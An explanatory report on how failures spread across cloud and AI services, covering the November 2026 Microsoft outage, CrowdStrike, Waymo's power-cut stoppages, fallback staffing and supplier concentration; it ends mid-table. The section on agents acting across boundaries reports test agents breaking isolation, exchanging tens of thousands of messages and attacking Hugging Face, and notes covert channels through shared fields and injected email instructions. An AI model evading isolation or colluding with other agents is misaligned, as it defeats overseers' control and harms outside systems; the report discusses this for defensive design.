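On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, lost access to their mailboxes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on Microsoft's figures. Some features of Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Copilot assistant also failed because they depend on Exchange. Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing.

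Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, counts more than 7.7 million reports in 60 hours on Downdetector, a site for reporting faults. That figure measures complaints rather than people harmed. Reports about Gmail also rose more than 40-fold, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed Gmail.

The failure began in gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them to the right service. Microsoft had divided these servers into thousands of units, separated by region so that a failure in one region would not spread to the next, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* draws on the company's final report of 20 November, which gives this sequence:

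1. In July, Microsoft enabled a software change that contained a latent fault. The change reached gateways worldwide over several weeks and did no visible harm for more than three months.
2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out. Teams automatically moved to a gateway that it shared with Exchange Online.
3. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a routine update.
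4. At 16:20 UTC, with North American demand at its peak, the combined load triggered the fault and servers stopped responding.
5. Microsoft's traffic system redirected requests to the remaining servers, which then failed too. When North America ran out of capacity, the traffic moved to other regions and the disruption became global.

At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. In an earlier account quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, said the fault had spread through the servers in less than two hours. He attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated problem the day before, not a routine update.

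The regional boundaries should have stopped the fifth step, but according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, a separate problem disabled the safeguards between partitions. The published accounts don't explain what that problem was, so it is hard to judge whether another company's partitions would have held.

Microsoft rolled out the July change in stages, much as cloud engineers recommend. Longer stages would probably not have helped, because the fault depended on load and hardware, not time. The company's load tests used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, while the fault was worse on newer ones. A test on the newest servers at peak load might have found it in an afternoon.

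### Why recovery took a day

Engineers needed three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems. Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and one executive described the response as a "fog of war".

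Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. Servers that came back without the update received a backlog of requests and failed again. The first partial repair came 15 hours after the outage began.

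Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because, unlike Exchange Online, they could move to Microsoft's other gateway system, which Lamanna described as "independent and heterogeneous". This gives some support to the engineers who favour different systems over identical copies, although Teams' automatic move between the two gateways had also helped cause the outage.

### How failover spreads an overload

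Failover works only if the remaining servers can handle the extra work. If 14% of servers are missing and demand stays the same, each of the others does about 16% more work. If 80% are missing, each does five times its usual work.

Suppose a service has ten equal regions, each running at 70% of its capacity. All ten have a latent fault that stops a region when its load passes 75%. A power cut shuts down one region. If the service sends all of that region's traffic to the other nine, their load rises to about 78%, and they fail too.

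| Rule for the lost region's traffic | Regions that fail | Users who lose service |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect all of it | 10 | 100% |
| Redirect none of it | 1 | 10% |
| Redirect it until the other regions reach 75% | 1 | About 3.6% |

The third rule needs load shedding, or rejecting some requests so that others get through. It works better than a strict boundary because it uses spare capacity. A triage service could reject requests for discharge letters first and keep its remaining capacity for patients.

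The limit is hard to choose because nobody knows the threshold of an undiscovered fault. An operator would have to guess the 75% in the example. A reasonable choice is the highest load at which engineers have tested the same hardware with realistic traffic. Microsoft's tests would have been falsely reassuring here because they used older machines.

The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that Microsoft began work in five areas after the outage, including load shedding, dividing traffic by geography and faster recovery. The recovery target is to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Microsoft will also make its failure zones smaller, partition gateway capacity and change what Teams does when a gateway fails, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

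Smaller zones would help only if the traffic rules also changed. In the example, the whole service would still fail with each region split into ten if it kept redirecting all traffic from failed zones. The cascade would just take more small failures to start.

### When the staging system fails

Staging also depends on software that can fail. On 28 September 2020, Microsoft engineers sent a change to a test version of Azure Active Directory, the system that checks users' identities when they sign in. Such changes normally pass through five groups, or rings, over several days, starting with one that has no customers. According to Microsoft's review, a latent fault made the deployment system misread its instructions and send the change to every ring at once.

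People then had trouble signing in to Outlook, Teams and other services for about three hours. CRN Australia's *Microsoft blames software 'code issue' for Office 365 outage* reports that customers of Azure's separate government cloud were among them. The same fault in the shared control system had disabled the staging and corrupted the records that automatic rollback relied on, so engineers had to reverse the change by hand.

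Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's security program, but the company sent data files describing new threats to every machine at once rather than in stages. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made the program look for a 21st value when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had been in the program since February, but no earlier file had exposed it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and many could not start up to receive a correction. Staff had to visit machines and delete the file, which took days in large organisations. Sending the file to 1% of these computers first would have crashed perhaps 85,000 and revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and let customers control when they arrive.

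| | Microsoft 365, 2026 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Azure sign-in, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Several weeks, with no visible harm | None for this type of file | Five rings planned, all reached at once |
| What spread the failure | Redirected traffic | The update itself | The deployment system |
| What slowed the repair | The change was months old, and restarted servers failed again | Crashed machines needed attention by hand | Automatic rollback used corrupted records |

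All three outages involved a latent fault, though Azure's was in the deployment system instead of the product. The other mechanisms varied, so no single improvement would have prevented all three outages.

A pause in updates, even a sensible one, can undo staging if the delayed updates then resume together. In 2026, Microsoft paused updates to a group of network gateways, and many resumed at the same time when the pause expired on 30 September. The surge disrupted services in 33 regions, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Some gateways also reported being healthy before they had reloaded their settings, so the update moved on to their backups too early and both were out of service together. OpenAI had a smaller incident of this kind in March, when a scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once and cut capacity for several models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI,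 2026).

An operator can reduce this risk by putting part of the decision in each cell. For example, software in the seventh cell could reject any version less than seven days old, even if the central system sends it. A fault in the central system could then reach only the cells whose waiting time had passed. Staff would need a way to override the rule in an emergency, and a fault in the rule's own code might affect every cell.

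Cells can also keep their own copy of the last settings that worked. The gateways that lost their connections on 30 September tried to fetch new settings for about half an hour and then returned to a stored copy. They reconnected well before Microsoft repaired the shared system.

### Shared parts behind separate models

Outages at AI suppliers show similar weaknesses, although the models were not at fault in the published cases. On 9 March 2026, Microsoft changed the settings for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its Azure cloud to ones that the installed software did not support. Microsoft made the change in stages, but the early stages included too few copies of the model for the fault to show. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that the rollout was complete before engineers could tell that customers had a problem.

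Customers in seven regions, from Australia to Norway, received errors. Monitoring was slow to flag them because it classified that type of error as a customer mistake. During the repair, a separate fault left the routing system with incomplete information about capacity, so it sent too much traffic to a few regions and left capacity elsewhere unused. The incident lasted just over 20 hours.

No other GPT model on Azure failed during that time, so a hospital with a second model ready could have switched to it. Spreading work over several regions might not have helped, because the same fault could have occurred in all of them.

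A boundary between regions held on 29 September. A deployment in central Sweden cleared stored data at a busy time, and requests to one internal service rose to about 20 times their normal level. Copies of that service failed a health check because they could not reach a database, although the database was healthy. The system restarted them repeatedly, which made the outage longer. AI requests in the region failed intermittently for almost six hours, but Microsoft reported no effect on other regions.

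Other failures spread through parts that customers rarely see. OpenAI described a settings change that made an internal service overload a shared system. As a result, OpenAI's API slowed down, its coding assistant Codex rejected valid requests, and some people could not sign in to ChatGPT. Azure's OpenAI service failed intermittently in several regions for more than seven hours on 29 May 2026 because a load-balancing system was running short of memory, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

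Two suppliers can still depend on the same component. During the November outage, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for reading Microsoft 365 email both returned errors. Two suppliers can also be unavailable at the same time by coincidence. Wolfia's *Degraded AI features* (2026) reports that a regional Azure OpenAI outage coincided with limits on the firm's use of Claude, and that the combination disrupted Wolfia's service for about 45 minutes. Wolfia then expanded from one Azure region to seven, which will help with a regional outage but not with an update like the one to GPT-5.2.

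A shared part can cause most of a service's downtime, even when the service has more than one model to use. If two model suppliers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both are out for about 13 minutes a year. But if every user must sign in through one identity system that is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the service loses nearly nine hours a year whichever model it uses. Buying a third model would barely change the total.

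| Shared part | What its failure does to every cell | A way to limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sends requests to the wrong servers or too many to one place | Keep the last working routes in each cell |
| Filters | Block every answer, or let every answer through | Run a copy in each cell and stage its updates |
| Identity system | Stops staff and agents from signing in | Let people who have already signed in keep working for a few hours |
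| Cloud region | Stops every cell in that region | Put cells in several regions and limit redirected traffic |

Each remedy has a drawback. Letting people stay signed in while the identity system is down also delays removing an attacker who is using a stolen account. Operators need to decide in advance what happens when a filter fails. A benefits agency might hold all letters until the filter works again, but a triage service that holds all its answers leaves patients waiting.

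System diagrams often omit such connections, so an operator should test the boundaries. Engineers can disconnect one cell during a quiet period and check whether the others are affected. They can also send artificial traffic to one cell until it overloads, and see where the excess goes. Starting in a separate test system is safest, though the November outage shows how much testing there can miss.

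### Agents that act across boundaries

Servers can spread failures beyond their cell by accident, but AI agents can also look for a way out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was using in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

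These agents were unusually good at getting around security, and their task involved hacking. An agent that updates addresses for a benefits agency has less reason to contact its counterparts, but it may run on the same weights as a far more capable agent. METR's finding also undermines the assumption that agents will work separately just because their designers meant them to.

Agents may therefore ignore a system prompt that tells them not to communicate, so something outside the model has to enforce the separation, as with a safety envelope. Each cell's agents need their own credentials, a network with no route to other cells, and storage that agents in other cells cannot write to. Even a shared notes field in a claimant's file can carry a message between cells, written by either an agent or an attacker.

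Some information has to cross the boundaries between groups. When a claimant moves to another district, a simple program could copy fixed fields such as name, date of birth and payment amount, and leave out free-text notes. A staff member could then read the notes and enter what the new office needs. This is slower and will lose some useful detail.

Strict separation makes monitoring easier. If agents in different cells should never exchange messages, a single message is reason to investigate, and nobody has to judge whether its content is harmful. Service-wide caps on payments and case changes still apply when agents cooperate.

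### Urgent patches and slow releases

Releasing a security patch in stages leaves most users exposed to a known flaw while engineers check the patch. Jason Henderson, who leads Microsoft's core 365 services, wrote in a November 2026 memo that a recent urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every system. Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* reports that he wanted to get from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour for the most urgent security problems. He acknowledged that Microsoft could not yet do this.

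AI is likely to increase the pressure. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. Defenders who find more flaws have more patches to release, and attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws first.

When a supplier patches software that customers install, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what the patch fixed. A staged release may therefore reveal a flaw while most users still have it. This is less of a problem for online services, because the code stays on the supplier's servers.

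However, CrowdStrike's files skipped staging because the company wanted to respond to new threats quickly, and this fastest route became its most dangerous. A hurried patch is also more likely to contain a mistake, since engineers have had less time to test it.

An invented example compares the risks. A service has 1,000,000 users and a patch with a 1% chance of being faulty. A faulty patch harms everyone who receives it. Each day, there is also a 0.1% chance of an attack that harms everyone who has not yet received the patch. The slow release follows the four-day schedule from the triage example (1%, 5%, 25%, then everyone). The table gives the average number of people harmed.

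| Release | Patch's fault shows within an hour | Patch's fault takes two days to show |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% for an hour, then everyone | About 140 | About 10,040 |
| Slow release | About 2,800 | About 3,200 |

For faults that show quickly, such as a crash, holding the release at 1% for one hour protects nearly as well as a slow release and avoids most of the exposure to attack. For faults that take longer to show, the slow release is best at these odds. If an attack were ten times as likely, the slow release would harm about 27,000 people on average in either column, more than even an immediate release to everyone.

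None of these schedules would catch a fault like the one in Microsoft's gateways, which had no effect for three months. Speed helps with such faults because the tools that release a patch in an hour can also remove a bad change in an hour. Faster repair is therefore part of the case for faster release, but that case depends on keeping at least a brief first stage and on automatic checks that can stop the release without waiting for a meeting.

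Serious faults usually show up quickly after a patch to the software around a model, such as its web server, but often don't after a change to the model's behaviour. In the triage example, a 1% canary had to run for three days to have a good chance of one recognised mistake, so an hour-long canary would reveal very little about a model that a supplier had retrained to resist prompt injection.

An operator can often protect people from an attack right away and repair the model more slowly. If attackers are hiding instructions in emails, a hospital can stop its assistant from reading emails within minutes, then roll out the retrained model in stages over several days. Staff would have to read the emails themselves in the meantime. This is much harder when the attacks arrive through something the service can't do without, such as the messages in which patients describe their symptoms.

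## Can people or older systems take over?

A hospital that stops its AI assistant from reading emails needs staff with time to read them. Every way of limiting a failure eventually relies on a fallback, the people, rules or older automation that take over when the operator withdraws the model. Cells reduce how much work the fallback receives, and a second model may delay the need for it, but neither helps much if the fallback can't do the work.

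Some systems only need to stop when they fail. A driverless car parked at the kerb is in a safe state, meaning it can stay there without causing harm. An ambulance dispatch service has no safe state, because people still have heart attacks while it is down. Many services fall between the two. A pension helpline can close for an afternoon with little harm, but not for a month.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on the surroundings. A car that stops in the middle of a junction can block an ambulance, even if everyone in the car is safe.

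### How large a failure staff can absorb

Suppose a health advice line takes 10,000 contacts an hour. An AI model handles 7,000 of them, and staff handle 3,000 but could handle 4,000. If the model fails everywhere, staff can take on only 1,000 of its contacts each hour, and the backlog grows by the other 6,000.

If the operator has divided the model's work into ten equal cells and one fails, staff receive 700 extra contacts and can answer them all. The largest cell they can cover is

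spare staff capacity ÷ model's load = 1,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 14%,

so the service needs at least seven equal cells. This limit changes a great deal with conditions on the day.

| Conditions | Contacts from the model that staff can absorb in an hour | Largest cell they can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 1,000 | 14% |
| 20% more contacts than usual | 400 | 5% |
| A tenth of staff absent | 600 | 9% |
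| Staff take 50% longer over the model's contacts | 667 | 10% |
| An old phone menu can deal with half of the failed cell's contacts | 2,000 | 29% |

When a tenth of the staff are absent, a busy hour leaves no spare capacity, so the operator should base the cell size on bad days like this. Keeping an older system running can help as much as doubling the spare staff, provided that system still works with current records.

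If the whole model were unavailable for 24 hours, the backlog would reach 144,000 contacts, however small the cells were. Once the model returned, staff could clear 1,000 contacts an hour, so catching up would take six days. Microsoft's email service was unavailable for nearly 24 hours in November 2026.

A weak fallback can also make an operator reluctant to switch off a faulty model. If the model wrongly downgrades 1 contact in 1,000, it harms seven people an hour. Switching it off leaves 6,000 people an hour waiting, which does more harm if the wait harms more than about 1 in 860 of them. If the operator catches the fault while only one cell has the new version, staff can take over that cell and nobody waits.

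### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which runs the fault-reporting site Downdetector, counted six major disruption days for four AI services between January and March 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Anthropic's Claude had 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

These figures come from reports by users in the United States. A day counted as a major disruption if a service received more than 10 times its median number of daily reports, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If that median covers all 471 days of data, a service that gained many users could have more such days in 2026 without becoming less reliable. A 20-minute failure and a 20-hour failure also count the same if both prompt enough reports.

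A hospital usually connects its own software to a model, and that connection may fail at different times from the public app. Ookla's count is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hospital would need its fallback, but it has risen enough that an operator shouldn't plan as though outages happened once a decade. The hospital should record each interruption to its own service and how long it lasted.

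### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers.

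Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). One worker for every 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times. But if 200 cars ask at once, the last waits nearly three minutes, assuming each answer takes a minute and all 70 workers are free. The power cut was a common cause, putting many cars in the same difficulty at once.

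KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, counts nearly 1,600 stops rather than cars. The second account is more plausible because Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas at the time. Some cars probably stopped more than once.

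Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Some cars also blocked each other, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that workers may have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

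The phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times during the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo could have reduced the demand for help by withdrawing its cars sooner. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling reporters that its cars were serving the city, and it paused service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Even after the pause, every car had to pull over or drive through the congestion to a depot.

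Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars therefore send fewer requests to remote workers, but rely more on their driving software in unusual conditions. Waymo also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

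None of the seven driverless vehicle developers that answered questions from US senator Ed Markey disclosed how often remote workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how large a failure the workers could handle. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, wants the government to require backup remote operations, and that Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

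Waymo faced another disruption on 18 November 2026, when floods hit the Bay Area. The company said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. At least two cars still got stuck, one of them in a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Reducing the fleet early probably left fewer cars to rescue, although a flood and a power cut are too different to compare directly.

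### British health services without email

During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, health staff lost a tool they used every day. England's National Health Service (NHS) switched to "other IT systems or paper records" under long-standing plans, according to the Arab News article *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*.

The most urgent work seems to have continued. A union leader said that life-threatening call-outs appeared unaffected, but that emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, which was creating a large backlog. Pharmacies had trouble communicating with doctors' offices, which delayed prescriptions. IBTimes Australia reports that hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer.

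Several of these problems occurred where one organisation had to pass information to another. A nurse can hand paper notes to a colleague on the same ward, but getting the information to a pharmacy across town takes a phone call or a courier. A hospital that tests its paper records only internally may miss problems of this kind.

Most of the evidence comes from statements made during the outage. The NHS had reason to reassure patients and the union had reason to stress the strain on staff, and neither said how many people were harmed.

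Phones were a useful fallback for local councils. Worcestershire County Council asked people to phone with urgent concerns about vulnerable adults and children, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026). Its online social care portals were still running, but users couldn't log in because the portals sent login messages by email. A benefits agency could have the same problem if staff needed the failed supplier's sign-in system to open their backup records.

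The Document Foundation's *Questions for Public Administrations* (2026) asks public bodies when they last tested their plans and which clinical functions have a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier. The foundation promotes open-source alternatives to Microsoft's software, so it has an interest in the answers, but the same questions could help any operator of an AI model.

### Do staff lose the skill?

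Staff may also become worse at a task they usually do with AI. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured how doctors performed without AI after using it routinely.

In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. They compared those done in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by 60 patients in every 1,000 examined.

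Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The season or an existing trend could also explain some of the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is uncertain even if AI caused it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

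| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results without AI had changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the software and may not have relied on it much.

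The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain lost skills after they stop using the software. That would help little when a model fails without warning, because staff have to take over immediately. The Polish study is closer to that situation, although its design is weaker.

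In both studies, doctors still did the whole examination themselves. Staff get less practice when a model handles entire contacts, so they could lose more skill, but neither study tested this. CISA and its partners warn that industrial operators who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it. A very reliable model could make this worse by giving staff few chances to work without it.

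### Keeping a fallback ready

Drills show how much work staff can do. The advice line could switch off one of its ten cells in a quiet hour, count how many contacts staff handle, and repeat the test in a busy hour. Testing the loss of the whole model live would leave 6,000 people waiting, but the operator can reproduce the pressure on a small scale by sending 5% of all contacts, or 500 an hour, to 17 of the 333 staff on duty. Any contacts they can't answer could go back to the model.

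**Regular manual work** gives staff practice between drills, but how much they need is unclear. The Polish doctors averaged 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after the software arrived. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much practice did not prevent it. Staff should at least practise the kinds of contact that the model normally handles, since these may be quite different from the ones passed to staff.

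**Minimum staffing** has to apply to every shift. An average of 4,000 contacts an hour over the week is little help if staff can handle only 3,000 an hour on Sunday night. Staff on call can add capacity, but if the model fails completely and they take two hours to arrive, 12,000 people join the backlog.

**Local records** let staff continue when they can't reach the main system. A hospital could save patients' medicines and appointments to a computer on each ward every hour, and print the most important pages at the start of each shift. The copies need protection from theft and will be slightly out of date. Staff also have to type their paper notes into the main system afterwards. At 4,000 contacts an hour, a 24-hour outage would create 3,200 hours of typing if each contact's note took two minutes to enter.

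**Priority rules** determine who gets help when staff can't help everyone. Suppose 3,000 of the advice line's 10,000 contacts an hour are urgent. Staff can answer 4,000 an hour, but they first have to find the urgent ones, which the model used to do. If answering a contact takes five minutes, staff can spend at most 30 seconds sorting each one and still answer all the urgent ones. At a minute each, sorting takes half their time and 1,000 urgent contacts go unanswered every hour. A recorded menu that asks about chest pain and breathing trouble could do some of the sorting, though it will miss people who don't recognise how ill they are.

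The model should return gradually in case the repair hasn't worked or the backlog overloads it. Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage* reports that Microsoft restored its email service in stages and checked that it was stable at each one, which took longer but made the recovery steadier. For the advice line, bringing back one of ten cells every hour would add 22,800 contacts to the backlog before staff caught up with new demand, compared with 5,700 if a cell returned every 15 minutes. The faster schedule may suit a model that was only unavailable, but if the model had been giving dangerous advice, the operator would need longer to check its answers.

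### What the fallback costs

If each contact takes five minutes, the model does the work of 583 people at any given time. An operator that wants staff to take over when the model fails has to keep some of those people employed.

| Equal cells | Staff needed to cover one failed cell | Share of the staff savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (undivided) | 583 | 100% |
| 4 | 146 | 25% |
| 7 | 83 | 14% |
| 20 | 29 | 5% |

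An undivided service with a full human fallback saves nothing on staff, but an operator that divides the service into seven cells keeps 86% of the savings. At £25 an hour, the model saves about £128 million a year in staff time, before subtracting about £18 million for spare staff. These figures exclude the cost of the model and the extra computers that small cells need.

When the model is working, the spare staff can check random samples of its answers, call patients to find out what happened to them, or handle a small group of patients without the model. This work can wait for a few hours during an outage, and some of it keeps staff in practice. The operator has to protect these jobs from later cuts, because a manager who has seen no failure for two years may consider cutting 83 people whose work can be postponed an easy way to save money.

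Paying for enough staff to replace the whole model rarely makes sense if the main reason to buy it was to save staff time. It is usually better to keep enough people for the urgent contacts and accept that the rest will wait. For the advice line, that means the 333 people already on duty, if they can sort contacts quickly enough. If every contact were urgent, as nearly all are in ambulance dispatch, the line would need 833 people on duty, and the model would be worth buying only if it gave better or faster answers.

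## Who should limit dependence on the same model?

A hospital with enough staff to handle its urgent contacts has done most of what it can for its own patients. But if every hospital in the region loses its model at the same time, the patients it would normally send elsewhere have nowhere to go. A hospital can't prevent this alone, because it doesn't know which models its neighbours and suppliers use. It also has too little reason to pay for a different model, since part of the benefit goes to other hospitals' patients.

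### Ten hospitals with the same backup

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI model to triage 1,000 contacts an hour. Five buy the model from supplier A and five from supplier B. All ten have chosen supplier C as their backup because it has the best record. C keeps capacity for 2,000 extra contacts an hour because it expects no more than two customers to need it at once. The hospitals test their backups once a year, on different days, and all ten tests succeed.

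| Event | Hospitals that switch to C | Contacts an hour that C cannot take |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital loses its connection to A | 1 | 0 |
| A has an outage | 5 | 3,000 |
| A and B rent servers in the same cloud region, and it fails | 10 | 8,000 |

The hospitals are worse off if B has no model of its own and resells C's under another name, because an outage at C then takes away both the main model and the backup of B's five hospitals. These hospitals may not know that both models come from C.

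One of A's hospitals could move its backup to a fourth supplier, D. Suppose this costs £100,000 a year more, A is down for ten hours a year, and each contact answered during an outage is worth £12. While A is down, its five hospitals share C's 2,000 places, so each has 400 contacts answered and 600 unanswered. The hospital that moves to D gets its other 600 answered. The remaining four now have 500 places each, so together they gain 400. Over the year, the move is worth

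- 10 × 600 × £12 = £72,000 to the hospital that pays for it, and
- 10 × 400 × £12 = £48,000 to the other four.

The total of £120,000 is more than D costs, but the hospital's own share is less than that cost, so the hospital will probably stay with C. A hospital that believes C can take all its contacts would expect no benefit from moving to D. The incentive is similar to the one in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, where each firm gains by adopting the more accurate tool even if all the firms end up worse off.

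Failures that happen together can also do more harm than the same number spread over a year. If one of ten hospitals loses its model, it can send ambulances to the other nine, but if five lose theirs at once, each of the remaining five has to help another hospital while treating its own patients.

Organisations that depend on the same model can all lose access to it without any technical fault. In June 2026, a US export-control order covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described the case in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Access to one model returned weeks later, but only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the other. A European hospital that used one of these models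 and kept the other as its backup would have lost both.

Organizations that do different work can still share a risk if they use the same supplier. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB researchers found shared risks among financial firms that used the same technology for different tasks. Similarly, a town's hospital, benefits office and bank could all depend on one model, and a regulator that looked only at hospitals would miss this shared dependence.

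### Operators, suppliers or supervisors

An operator knows which of its tasks can't wait and how much its staff can do without the model. It can add protections to its next contract without waiting for a new law. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers to explain how they have built AI into a product and where the product's models run. They also want suppliers to warn customers of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A hospital could go further and require B to disclose whose model it resells, and C to disclose how many customers share its spare capacity.

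But a single hospital has little bargaining power with a large AI company, and C may refuse to discuss its other customers. Hospitals could get better terms by negotiating together, although a joint purchase might put all ten on the same model. A hospital that avoids a widely used model may also have to accept a weaker one, so its own patients would face more everyday mistakes while part of the benefit goes to others.

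Duties on a few suppliers would cover thousands of services. Only the developer can correct a model's weights for everyone, and it can also delay an update or keep an old version running. The developer can also see when several customers need its spare capacity at once, which the customers can't see themselves.

The main objection is that testing duties do little to limit how many people one failure can affect. A supplier also sees only part of the sector. C doesn't know what will happen to the contacts it turns away, and if it sells through resellers, it may not know that its model answers emergency calls. C also earns more as its market share grows, so it has little reason to limit that share. Expensive duties could also drive out smaller suppliers and leave hospitals with fewer alternatives.

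A supervisor, a public authority that oversees a sector, can require every hospital and supplier to disclose its arrangements. It can also count the harm to all ten hospitals' patients when it decides whether a second supplier is worth the cost. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made a similar case for direct oversight of cloud companies in 2021, concluding that growing reliance on a few suppliers could otherwise make the financial system less stable.

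However, supervisors often don't know who uses which model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, set out ways to find out in *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025). Some of its indicators are indirect signs of AI use. These are a weak basis for telling a bank to change its model, especially since a supplier can replace the model behind a product between annual surveys.

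A poorly informed supervisor could make matters worse by moving hospitals off the best model, or by publishing a list of acceptable suppliers that everyone treats as a recommendation. Financial supervisors already have experience with technology suppliers, but a water or health regulator may have to build that expertise from scratch.

### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the rules or guidance below caps the share of a critical service that can depend on one model. Most require or recommend risk management, testing or incident reports, which can make faults rarer or shorter.

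| Rules or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Closest they come to limiting reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but the main duties start in December 2027 or later | Mention backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, and duties already apply | Treat wide use as a reason for stricter duties |
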